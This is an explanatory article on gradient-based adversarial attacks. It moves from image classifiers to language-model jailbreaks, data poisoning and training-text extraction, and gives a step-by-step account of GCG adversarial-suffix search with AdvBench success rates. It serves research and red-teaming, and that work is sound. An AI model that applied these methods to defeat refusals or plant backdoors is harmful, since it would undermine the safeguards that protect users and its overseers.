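# Gradient-based attacks on language models: jailbreaks, data poisoning and the extraction of memorised text

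## Adversarial examples, and what changes when the input is text

An adversarial example is an input deliberately computed or chosen to make a machine-learning model behave wrongly. In the standard illustration, an attacker makes an image classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by shifting every pixel by an amount too small to see, in directions computed from the classifier. Researchers developed the method on images, spam and malware, and later applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots. An attacker can search for a prompt that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse (a jailbreak), for training documents that plant a chosen behaviour (data poisoning), or for a prompt that makes the model reproduce text from its training data. Each attack also has a cruder version in which a person writes the prompt or document by hand,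 so each computed attack is worth comparing with its handwritten version to see how much the computation adds.

### Loss, gradient and next-token prediction

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier takes pixel brightnesses as input and outputs a probability for each possible label. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. For a picture of a panda, the loss is about 0.11 if the classifier gives "panda" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1.

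The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when one number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A standard procedure called backpropagation computes the whole list at once. Training computes the slopes for the weights on some examples, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same procedure to compute the slopes for the input.

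A language model fits this description too. Software first cuts the text into tokens, entries of a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or fragments, and the model outputs a probability for every entry as the next token. In training, the loss at each position is the negative log probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage $y$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens, and its negative logarithm is a sum:

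$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Chatbots go through further training to follow instructions and decline some requests, but underneath they still predict the next token.

### Attacks on images

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than the deep networks of the 2010s. According to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), early work on spam filters showed that a few well-chosen edits to an email could deceive a linear classifier, and Battista Biggio and his co-workers then produced the first attacks that used gradients. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes one such attack, on detectors of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in a file's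 structure. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but cannot safely remove them, so the search could only raise the counts, up to a fixed total. Against one common type of detector, a linear support vector machine, five to ten additions were almost always enough. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the detector's internals and trained a substitute on 100 sample files. Neural networks were harder to evade at first because their output was so flat in places that the gradient was close to zero and the search could not progress. Adding a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files allowed it to progress.

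The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that moves an image $x$ to a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l,\; x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the second condition keeps the result a valid image. For every network and image tested, an approximate search found a solution that was hard to tell from the original by eye. On handwritten digits, the computed changes caused every image to be misclassified, while random noise about sixteen times larger, which made the images hardly readable, left about half of them correctly classified. Some of the changes also transferred, meaning that images altered using one model were misclassified by another. Changes computed on one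 small network caused a 20.3% error rate on a second, while random noise more than four times as large caused 5%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation of why this happens. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Raising each input with a positive weight by a tiny $\epsilon$, and lowering each input with a negative weight by the same amount, increases the score every time. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If the weights have size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, these changes raise the score by about 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically shift the score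 by about 0.02.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors guessed that they are close enough for one step to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

A network that read clean digits well misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered this way. To force a particular wrong answer $t$, the attacker reverses the sign of the step to lower the loss on $t$ (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). Most attacks on language models take this targeted form.

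The stronger successor, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. After each one it puts any input that has strayed too far back on the edge of the permitted range:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255\}.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the operation that puts values back within the bound, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128. All the pixels can change at once, each within its own range.

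Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted this search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that it ended at nearly the same loss each time. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also built a defence on the search, adversarial training, in which the attacker's maximum sits inside the trainer's minimum:

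$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In practice the trainer attacks each batch of images and then trains on the attacked versions. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On it, the defended network correctly labelled 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% of images altered by the one-step attack and 45.8% of images altered by twenty steps of the stronger attack.

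Nine years of work on this problem have brought partial progress. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for the 8/255 bound on CIFAR-10, an undefended network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. Mądry's network scores 44.04% under attack on the leaderboard's standard tests, and the top entry, whose makers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data, scores 73.71%. Defences also reduce accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the data set and the bound.

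Even these figures depend on how hard the testers tried. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, because a defence can spoil the gradient and make gradient-based searches fail without removing any adversarial examples. One RobustBench entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the testers added attacks computed on the older network it was built from.

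### Three optimisation problems

Carlini and his co-authors also ask that every study state its threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute gradients. Everyone has this access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, which sometimes include probabilities.

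In the table below, $x$ is a user's request, $a$ is the tokens an attacker chooses, $y$ is a target output, $D$ is the ordinary training data, $P$ is the documents an attacker slips into $D$, and $s$ is a passage of $D$.

| | Forcing an output | Poisoning | Extracting training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | $\min_a\, -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, a)$ | $\min_P\, L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_P)$, where $\theta_P$ are the weights after training on $D \cup P$ | $\max_a\, p_\theta(s \mid a)$, with $s$ in $D$ |
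| Attacker controls | Part or all of the prompt | A small share of the training data | The prompt |
| Attacker knows | The weights, or only outputs | At best the model's design and some of $D$; the final weights do not exist yet | The weights, or only outputs; in a real attack, usually not $s$ |
| Attacker wants | The text $y$, or a response that begins with it | A chosen behaviour after training | A true copy of $s$ |

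The objective in the first column is the token-forcing loss. Suppose $x$ asks for a bread recipe and $y$ is "The museum opens at nine". The attacker looks for extra tokens $a$ that make $y$ the model's most likely reply. For a jailbreak, $y$ is typically the opening of a compliant answer, which the attacker hopes the model will continue. The same formula covers prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

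Poisoning is much harder to compute because it involves one optimisation nested inside another. To score a candidate $P$ exactly, the attacker would have to train the model on it and evaluate the result. One way to avoid this is gradient matching, which picks documents whose effect on the weights is similar to that of the text the attacker wants the model to learn. The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ often counts only inputs that contain a chosen trigger phrase, in which case the planted behaviour is called a backdoor.

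Extraction looks like the first problem again, since raising a probability and lowering its negative logarithm are the same thing. The difference is in $s$. An attacker who does not have the passage cannot compute the objective at all, so researchers run the calculation on passages they already know to be in the training data. They must then show that the words came out of the weights and were not smuggled in through the prompt, and each study needs its own definition of memorised text to do so. (In older surveys "extraction" can mean something else: Kotyan (2023), in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning*, uses it for stealing a model's parameters.)

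### What text changes

An attacker can change an image slightly by raising a pixel's brightness from 120 to 121, but text doesn't allow such small changes. Token numbers are whole, and tokens 4,217 and 4,218 may be unrelated words. An attacker can still compute a gradient, because the model turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of ordinary numbers. But a small step from one embedding lands on a point that matches no token, so nobody can type it into a chat window. Only someone running the model can feed it such points directly, as a soft prompt.

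Biggio and his co-workers had already met a mild form of this problem, since a keyword count has to be a whole number. They suggested listing the permitted neighbours of the current input and moving to the one that best lines up with the gradient. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the 2023 algorithm best known for jailbreaks, does something similar with single-token swaps. However, a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a larger change, so the gradient's prediction may be badly wrong. With twenty free positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are a million possible single swaps from any given prompt and about $10^{94}$ possible prompts.

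Text also has no agreed equivalent of the 8/255 bound on images. Inserting "not" changes one token and reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every token and preserve it. The bound on images was meant to guarantee that the correct label stayed the same, since turning a cat into a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that jailbreaks lack this constraint. If a model should never give certain answers, it should not give them after any prompt, so the attacker's search has no natural boundary. Yet some prompts plainly should not count as jailbreaks, such as a request to repeat a harmful sentence that the user has just typed, because repeating it reveals nothing new.

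Deciding whether an attack succeeded is no easier. A classifier's label can be checked against a list of correct labels, but a language model's reply has to be judged for harm. Early jailbreak studies searched the reply for stock phrases, and later ones mostly ask a second language model whether the reply is harmful. Rando and his co-authors point out that many judges count any reply short of a refusal as a success, even a useless one, and that an attacker can fool the judge because it is also a model. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can also get a near-perfect score while missing the same harmful replies that the judge misses.

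### The claim that the field has stalled

The four authors, who work at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, conclude from these difficulties that, in the words of their subtitle, "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They first circulated the paper in 2025 and revised it for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper argues that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and it works through six areas, including jailbreaks, poisoning, prompt injection and unlearning (making a model forget). The six don't include extracting training text, but they do include the related problem of telling whether a given passage was in the training data. A model's knowledge of a novel's plot doesn't settle this, because the model may have learned the plot from reviews and encyclopaedia entries without being trained on the book.

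Rando and colleagues make two testable claims about solving these problems. First, optimising over tokens is so inefficient that it comes close to random search, and people writing prompts by hand still find worse failures than any algorithm does. The evidence they cite for the success of handwritten prompts dates from 2024. Second, nobody has a good account of what makes a poison effective against language models, or a way to optimise one. Poisoning also has to survive several stages of training, each of which can overwrite the effects of the previous one, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because a single training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars. Evaluation is also difficult, they add, because companies change their commercial models without notice, so a result may concern a system that no longer exists a few months later.

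The image results weaken part of this argument. The image problem had a precise definition, simple scoring and strong automatic attacks, yet attacks still succeed on a quarter of the images. The precise definition let researchers measure the improvement from 44% to 74%, but the problem remained hard. Rando and his co-authors accept this, and argue that a field that cannot solve its well-defined problems has little hope of solving vaguer ones. They want researchers to state whether the purpose of a paper is to expose a real danger or to do science. They accept vague goals in the first case, but think narrow formal problems are the better choice in the second.

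The paper reports four opposing views. One is that the difficulty is a sign of progress, because researchers have left toy problems for real ones. Researchers could still set up a toy problem for text, such as jailbreaks restricted to a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to. Another view is that jailbreaks are easier to defend against than image attacks. An image classifier must label guacamole correctly and never label a cat as guacamole, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid ever explaining how to build a bomb. The paper's counterargument is that people can split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts. Some defenders try to detect the forbidden behaviour in the model's internal activations, but the paper notes that similar detectors for adversarial images looked good until someone attacked them properly.

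A more practical position is that a company can layer filters and monitors, keep the details private and make failures rare enough. Rando and his co-authors grant that this protects users, but they worry that outsiders cannot test defences whose details are private, and that obscurity has hidden serious weaknesses in other kinds of software.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Carlini and his co-authors think this may well be true of the average attempt, but they see almost no improvement against the best attempt an attacker can find. Ordinary testing measures only resistance to the average attempt. They calculate that a tester who tries a million random inputs on a system that fails once in a billion has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail.

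## How a gradient guides a search over tokens

An attacker with white-box access can do better than trying prompts at random, because the gradient can be used to estimate, with little compute, how the loss would change after any single-token swap. The estimate is often wrong. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers kept using it but changed how much their searches relied on it.

### The HotFlip estimate

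Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a neural network that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. Replacing one letter in a story about the township of Soweto changed the network's prediction from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. To find such swaps, they needed a way to apply a gradient, which describes the effect of very small changes, to replacing a whole letter.

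Their solution works for tokens as well as letters. Take one position in the prompt. Its one-hot vector $x$ is as long as the vocabulary, with a one at the token in use and zeros elsewhere. The model turns this vector into an embedding by a weighted sum over all the embeddings in its table:

$$e = \sum_v x_v\, e_v.$$

With a single one in $x$, the sum just looks up one entry. But the formula also makes sense for fractions, so backpropagation can compute a slope for every entry of $x$, including the zeros. By the chain rule, the slope for token $v$ is the dot product $\nabla_e L \cdot e_v$, which multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Swapping the current token $a$ for $v$ lowers $x_a$ from 1 to 0 and raises $x_v$ from 0 to 1. If the slopes stayed constant along the way, the loss would change by

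$$L(e_v) - L(e_a) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a} \;=\; (e_v - e_a)\cdot \nabla_e L.$$

So the predicted change is the difference between the two embeddings, multiplied by the gradient at the current token.

Gradients are attractive because they reduce the computation needed to compare token swaps. One forward pass (running the model once) and one backward pass (backpropagation) give the gradient at every position, and estimating the effect of each candidate token then takes one dot product. With 20 free positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, testing every single-token swap exactly would take about 640,000 forward passes.

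HotFlip ranked swaps at every position in the text and took those with the largest predicted effect. To make several changes, it used a beam search, which keeps a handful of partly finished candidates, and scored each candidate by the sum of its predicted effects rather than by its true loss. This was enough to fool the news classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic, and it worked much better than trying random letters.

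Swapping whole words in film reviews was harder, because one word can change the correct label. Ebrahimi and his co-authors allowed only swaps between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and found just 41 successful changes, for 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Jailbreaks don't have this restriction, and Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, suspect that the old concern with preserving meaning partly explains why nobody had built a reliable attack of this kind on chatbots earlier.

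### Why the best-ranked token can be the worst

A toy model with four tokens and two-number embeddings shows how the estimate fails. The current token $a$ has the embedding $(0,0)$, and the loss is

$$L(e) = (e_1 - 1)^2 + (e_2 - 0.5)^2.$$

At $(0,0)$ the loss is 1.25 and the gradient is $(-2, -1)$, so raising either number lowers the loss, at least at first.

| Token | Embedding | Predicted change | True loss | True change |
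|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (current) | (0, 0) | – | 1.25 | – |
| $b$ | (1, 0) | −2 | 0.25 | −1 |
| $c$ | (0, 1) | −1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| $d$ | (2, 2) | −6 | 3.25 | +2 |

The estimate ranks $d$ far ahead of the others, but $d$ is the only swap that raises the loss. The loss is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at $(1, 0.5)$, and $d$ lies in roughly the right direction but well past that point. For this loss, the estimate puts the new value too low by exactly the squared length of the step, which is 1 for $b$ and $c$ and 8 for $d$. Language models have much more irregular losses, but a token swap can overshoot in the same way.

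In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point to another weakness of the dot product, which is that it favours long steps even in poor directions. If the toy vocabulary also had a token at $(3, -1)$, its predicted change would be −5, better than that of $b$, but its true change would be +5. *TAO-Attack* ranks candidates first by direction, using the cosine of the angle between the step and the downhill direction, and then by predicted effect. On direction, $b$ scores 0.89 and the new token 0.71, which puts these two in the right order. But $d$ scores highest, at 0.95, and the only way to discover that it overshoots is to run the model with $d$ in place.

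### From ranking to shortlisting

The remedy is to use the estimate only to shortlist tokens, then choose among them by the true loss. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used this method to find short token sequences that push a model towards one answer on any input. They began with a filler such as "the the the", averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, and took the 20 to 100 best-ranked tokens at each position. They then ran the model on these candidates, working from left to right, and kept those with the lowest loss. On a sentiment classifier, testing more candidates per position made the triggers much stronger. One attack with a single-word trigger cut a model's accuracy on one class of sentence pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. They also attacked GPT-2, an early language model, with a six-token trigger.

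In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the search to study what language models learn in training, rather than to attack them. They suspected that poorly worded handwritten questions were hiding some of what the models had learned. Their search picks one position, shortlists the tokens with the best predicted effect there, measures the exact effect of each, and keeps the best one. It computes the shortlist on one batch of examples and tests the tokens on another, so that a token isn't chosen only because it suits the examples used to shortlist it.

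In the AutoPrompt experiments, the model RoBERTa judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 85.2% of the time with a prompt that Shin and his co-authors wrote themselves, and 91.4% of the time with a computed prompt that reads as a jumble of unrelated words. On a test of factual recall, the right answer ranked first in 43.3% of cases with computed prompts, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt. The sentiment search took two days on eight graphics processors, including time spent trying different settings.

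### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG, which Zou and his co-authors published in 2023, is AutoPrompt with one substantial change. AutoPrompt commits itself to a position before testing anything. GCG considers every position at every step, and lets the tests settle where the swap should go as well as which token to use. In the standard setting the attacker appends a 20-token adversarial suffix to a request and repeats these steps 500 times:

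1. Compute the token-forcing loss and its gradient for the one-hot vector at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the lowest predicted loss. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random, choosing first a position and then a token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 altered prompts and adopt the one with the lowest true loss.

Step 3 ignores rank when it draws tokens from a shortlist, so the 256th token is as likely to be tested as the first. The gradient only excludes the other 99% of the vocabulary. In the toy example, a shortlist of three would contain $b$, $c$ and $d$, and exact tests would pick $b$. A shortlist of one would contain only $d$, and the search would switch to $d$ even though the loss rises, because the published procedure adopts the best swap it has tested without comparing it with the current prompt.

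| Method | Positions open in one step | What decides the swap |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | All | The estimate |
| Universal triggers | All, in turn from left to right | True loss of shortlisted tokens |
| AutoPrompt | One | True loss of shortlisted tokens |
| GCG | All | True loss of a random sample from every shortlist |

GCG combines HotFlip's freedom to change any position with AutoPrompt's exact tests. Zou and his co-authors call the difference from AutoPrompt "seemingly minor" and report that it had a surprisingly large effect on success rates, but they don't explain why. One plausible reason is that often no replacement at a single position helps, and AutoPrompt, which tries only one position per step, then wastes the step. Another possible reason is that the settings put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage. Both methods ran 512 tests per step with shortlists of 256 tokens, but AutoPrompt draws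 from only one shortlist per step. If it was run exactly as these settings describe, at least half of its tests were repeats.

A full run makes 500 × 512 = 256,000 tests, fewer than the 640,000 needed to try every single-token swap in the starting suffix. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different 20-token suffixes, so the search tests only a tiny fraction of them. If the run succeeds, either good suffixes are common or the gradient and the exact tests together are steering the search well, but you can't tell which from the success alone.

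Testing the candidates takes up nearly all the time. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* reports times of 9.2 seconds a step and 1.3 hours a prompt, and proposes another filter to reduce them. A small, fast model computes the loss of every candidate while the target model computes it for a few. The more similarly the two models rank those few, the fewer candidates the target model then has to test.

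Zou and his co-authors chose a target text that opens the reply by agreeing to the request and repeating it, for example "Sure, here is a recipe for bread". Targeting a complete answer would restrict the search to one wording when many would do. Targeting "Sure" alone can fail because a suffix that tells the model to forget the recipe and tell a joke instead also makes "Sure" more likely.

To find a suffix that works on many requests, the procedure limits the length of each request's gradient, then sums the gradients and the losses across requests. It adds new requests only when the current suffix succeeds on the earlier ones, which worked better than starting with the full set. The procedure can also sum across models that share a vocabulary, because a one-hot gradient has one entry per token. The entry for "bread" is in the same position for each model, even if the models place the word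 at unrelated points in their embedding spaces.

### Relaxing tokens to continuous vectors

An attacker can let the embeddings vary freely instead of jumping between tokens. The attacker then follows the gradient in small steps, as in attacks on images, and converts the result to tokens at the end. The small steps are easy (Zou and his co-authors found it "relatively trivial" to attack models with soft prompts), but the conversion is difficult.

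In the toy example, free optimisation ends at $(1, 0.5)$, where the loss is zero. No token has that embedding, and rounding to the nearest one, $b$, raises the loss only to 0.25. The nearest token is also the best one here because the toy loss equals the squared distance from $(1, 0.5)$. With a language model, the nearest token is not guaranteed to be the best. The attack also has to round twenty positions, and the ideal vector at each position depends on the vectors at all the others, so each rounding changes the conditions for which the rest were optimised.

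Rounding after every step makes the search sensitive to step size. Wallace and his co-authors tried a form of projected gradient descent that takes one step from the current embedding and moves to the nearest token. From $(0,0)$, a step of 0.1 times the gradient lands on $(0.2, 0.1)$, which rounds back to $a$, so the search never moves. Step sizes between 0.25 and 0.875 lead to $b$, and larger ones lead to $d$. Wallace's team found that the method converged more slowly than shortlisting and dropped it.

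PEZ, a 2023 method by Wen and colleagues, avoids getting stuck by keeping the unrounded vector. As Zou and his co-authors describe it, PEZ computes the gradient at the nearest token but applies the step to the unrounded vector, so small steps accumulate. With the same step size of 0.1, the unrounded vector reaches $(0.6, 0.3)$ after three steps, and the nearest token is now $b$. But the gradient at $b$ is $(0, -1)$, so further steps move the vector upwards, and four steps later the nearest token is $c$, which has five times the loss.

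GBDA, a 2021 method by Guo and colleagues, relaxes the choice of token instead of the embedding. It keeps a probability for every token at each position, and gets gradients for these probabilities by using the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to random sampling. However, a blend of tokens can have a low loss even when the individual tokens in it don't. Blending the toy embeddings in the proportions one quarter $a$, one half $b$ and one quarter $d$ gives exactly $(1, 0.5)$, with zero loss. Drawing one actual token in those proportions gives an average loss of 1.25, no better than the starting point. Lowering the temperature, a setting of the approximation, pushes each blend closer to a single token but makes the gradients rougher.

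In the 2023 comparison, neither PEZ nor GBDA made either model tested produce an exact target string. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced a rival method and covers only one set of settings, so it is better evidence about the state of these two algorithms than about relaxation in general.

### Tokens that do not survive as text

A search over tokens can end on a sequence that nobody can type. The attacker works with token numbers, but a chat window accepts text, which the model's software splits into tokens by its own rules. Suppose a vocabulary contains "mus", "eum" and "museum", and the search returns "mus" followed by "eum". Together they spell "museum", which the software will normally turn into the single token "museum". The model then receives a different prompt from the one that had the low loss, with one token in place of two, a different embedding, and every later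 token one place earlier.

Wallace and his co-authors had this problem when they attacked GPT-2. After each swap, they converted the trigger to text and back and continued from the result. This conversion rarely affected the search for triggers of three to six tokens. A 20-token suffix has more places where neighbouring tokens can merge, so the check matters more. An attacker can also discard any candidate that changes during the conversion, which leaves fewer to choose from. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can feed it token numbers directly and avoid the problem.

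### Do the prompts exist at all?

A search may fail because it was too weak or because there was nothing to find. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a prompt for bad behaviour always exists. Their abstract states this for "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", but the result depends heavily on those assumptions.

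They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part and may be tiny. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to 1. After any prompt whatever, the average score of $P_-$ must be at or below some negative number $\gamma$. The two parts must also stay distinguishable: when $P_-$ produces text, each new sentence must on average favour $P_-$ over $P_+$ by at least $\beta$ on a logarithmic scale.

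The proof works like a detective weighing evidence. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the text comes from the bad part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A prompt made of sentences drawn from $P_-$ raises the logarithm of these odds by at least $\beta$ per sentence on average. Enough sentences overcome any starting weight, and from then on the whole model continues as $P_-$ would. The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$ within

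$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. For a bad part with a weight of one in a billion, $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about five sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 more.

Other precautions increase the prompt length required for an attack but don't make the attack impossible. A fixed opening instruction to behave well increases the required length by an amount proportional to its own length. Generating $n$ replies and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds $\log n / \beta$ sentences. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for $P_+$, so the user needs more text than in a single prompt.

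To test this, Wolf and his co-authors fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model, to be disagreeable. They used the copy in place of $P_-$ and fed its sentences to the original. The original turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, close to what their fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ predicted, and an opening instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. They also estimated that $\beta$ was five times smaller for the model before its safety training. They conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, which would shorten the prompt needed to elicit it.

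The theorem assumes more than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour. A model that is rude in one sentence out of every thousand, at random and regardless of the prompt, has a non-zero probability of rudeness, but no prompt can make it more likely to be rude. The theorem doesn't cover this model because no fixed share of it is consistently rude. Whether the theorem applies to a safety-trained model therefore depends on whether the model still contains a part that stays bad after any prompt, or whether its bad behaviour is more like scattered errors. The Llama experiment supports the first possibility, but only for disagreeableness in one 2023 model.

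The theorem's prompts are also very different from a GCG suffix. They are readable sentences in the style of the behaviour itself and require no gradient, so the theorem better describes handwritten jailbreaks that draw a model into a role. The proof shows how to build the prompt, but the method needs samples from $P_-$, and Wolf and his co-authors acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract that part from a model. A fine-tuned copy can stand in for it, but an attacker who can make such a copy already has a model that misbehaves, and would want the prompts mainly for use against someone else's model.

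### What short prompts can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) apply control theory, the study of how far an input can steer a system, to language models. They fix a passage of text and call an output reachable if placing some sequence of up to $k$ tokens in front of the passage makes that output the model's most likely continuation.

Their theorem gives a limit on reachability, for one component of the model. An attention layer is the part that moves information between positions, and its output at each position is a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens. Bhargava and his co-authors show that $k$ added tokens can contribute at most $kc$, where the constant $c$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest embedding the attacker may use. Now take the output that the fixed text would produce alone, and let $z_\perp$ be the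 component of it that points away from the target. If at any position

$$\|z_\perp\| > kc,$$

then no $k$ tokens can cancel it and the target is out of reach. The limit rises in proportion to $k$, so longer prompts rule out less. The result covers a single layer, whereas a language model stacks dozens with other operations in between, and $c$ contains an exponential that can make the limit too generous to exclude much.

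"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" reports experiments on whole models (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b), using Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens. The experiments searched for a short prompt that, when added to a passage, would make a chosen token the model's top choice for the next one. They used GCG for prompts of four to ten tokens and a different greedy search, which worked better, for shorter ones. With at most ten added tokens, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the passage's true next token, a fairly easy target because it is often likely to begin with. The success rate was at least 85% for the 75 tokens that the model itself ranked highest, and 46% for Falcon-7b when targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking. Some of the least likely tokens needed four added tokens or fewer, and among the targets reached, a low starting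 rank did not mean a longer prompt. A token's low probability before an attack is therefore poor evidence that an attack can't make it the model's top choice.

All of these targets are single tokens. Even if short prompts can produce any single token, they cannot produce every longer text when the model always picks its most likely token, because each prompt then produces exactly one reply. There are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens and about $10^{135}$ texts of 30 tokens, so for a given request, at most one 30-token text in $10^{45}$ can be produced by adding such a suffix. Nearly all 30-token texts are gibberish that no attacker wants, and the count doesn't show whether any particular sentence can be produced.

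An existence proof also doesn't show how many suitable prompts there are or whether a gradient leads towards them. When Wallace and his co-authors restarted their search from different points, the final losses were similar, which suggests that effective triggers are plentiful for the small models they attacked. If only a few of $10^{90}$ possible suffixes work on a model, a search of 256,000 tests could fail every time, so its failure wouldn't show that the model is safe. Bhargava and his co-authors found no prompt for 54% of their evenly drawn targets. Some of these targets may be impossible to reach with ten tokens, and others may have a prompt that GCG didn't find.

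## Jailbreak experiments on models with open weights

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that the searches then available could not reliably jailbreak a chatbot through text alone, although their attacks on models that also accept images succeeded. According to Zou and colleagues, the image attacks often needed to force only the first token of the reply. A month later GCG, which Carlini and Nasr helped develop, jailbroke two open-weight chatbots, showing that the earlier text attacks had failed because the searches were weak, not because the models were strong.

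### AdvBench and the first reliable suffixes

To measure the attack, Zou and his co-authors built a benchmark called AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. The strings are 3 to 44 tokens long, 16 on average, and the attacker must make the model output each one exactly. In the string tests, the attacker's tokens are the user's entire message, not a suffix to a request. For the requests, the attacker succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

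The targets were Vicuna-7B, which its makers trained partly on ChatGPT's replies, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had tuned much more heavily for safety. The "7B" means seven billion weights. Each method could choose 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps. The two relaxation methods, PEZ and GBDA, also ran 16 searches at once and kept the best result. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | One suffix per request | Shared suffix, 25 training requests | Shared suffix, 100 new requests |
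|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |
| | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

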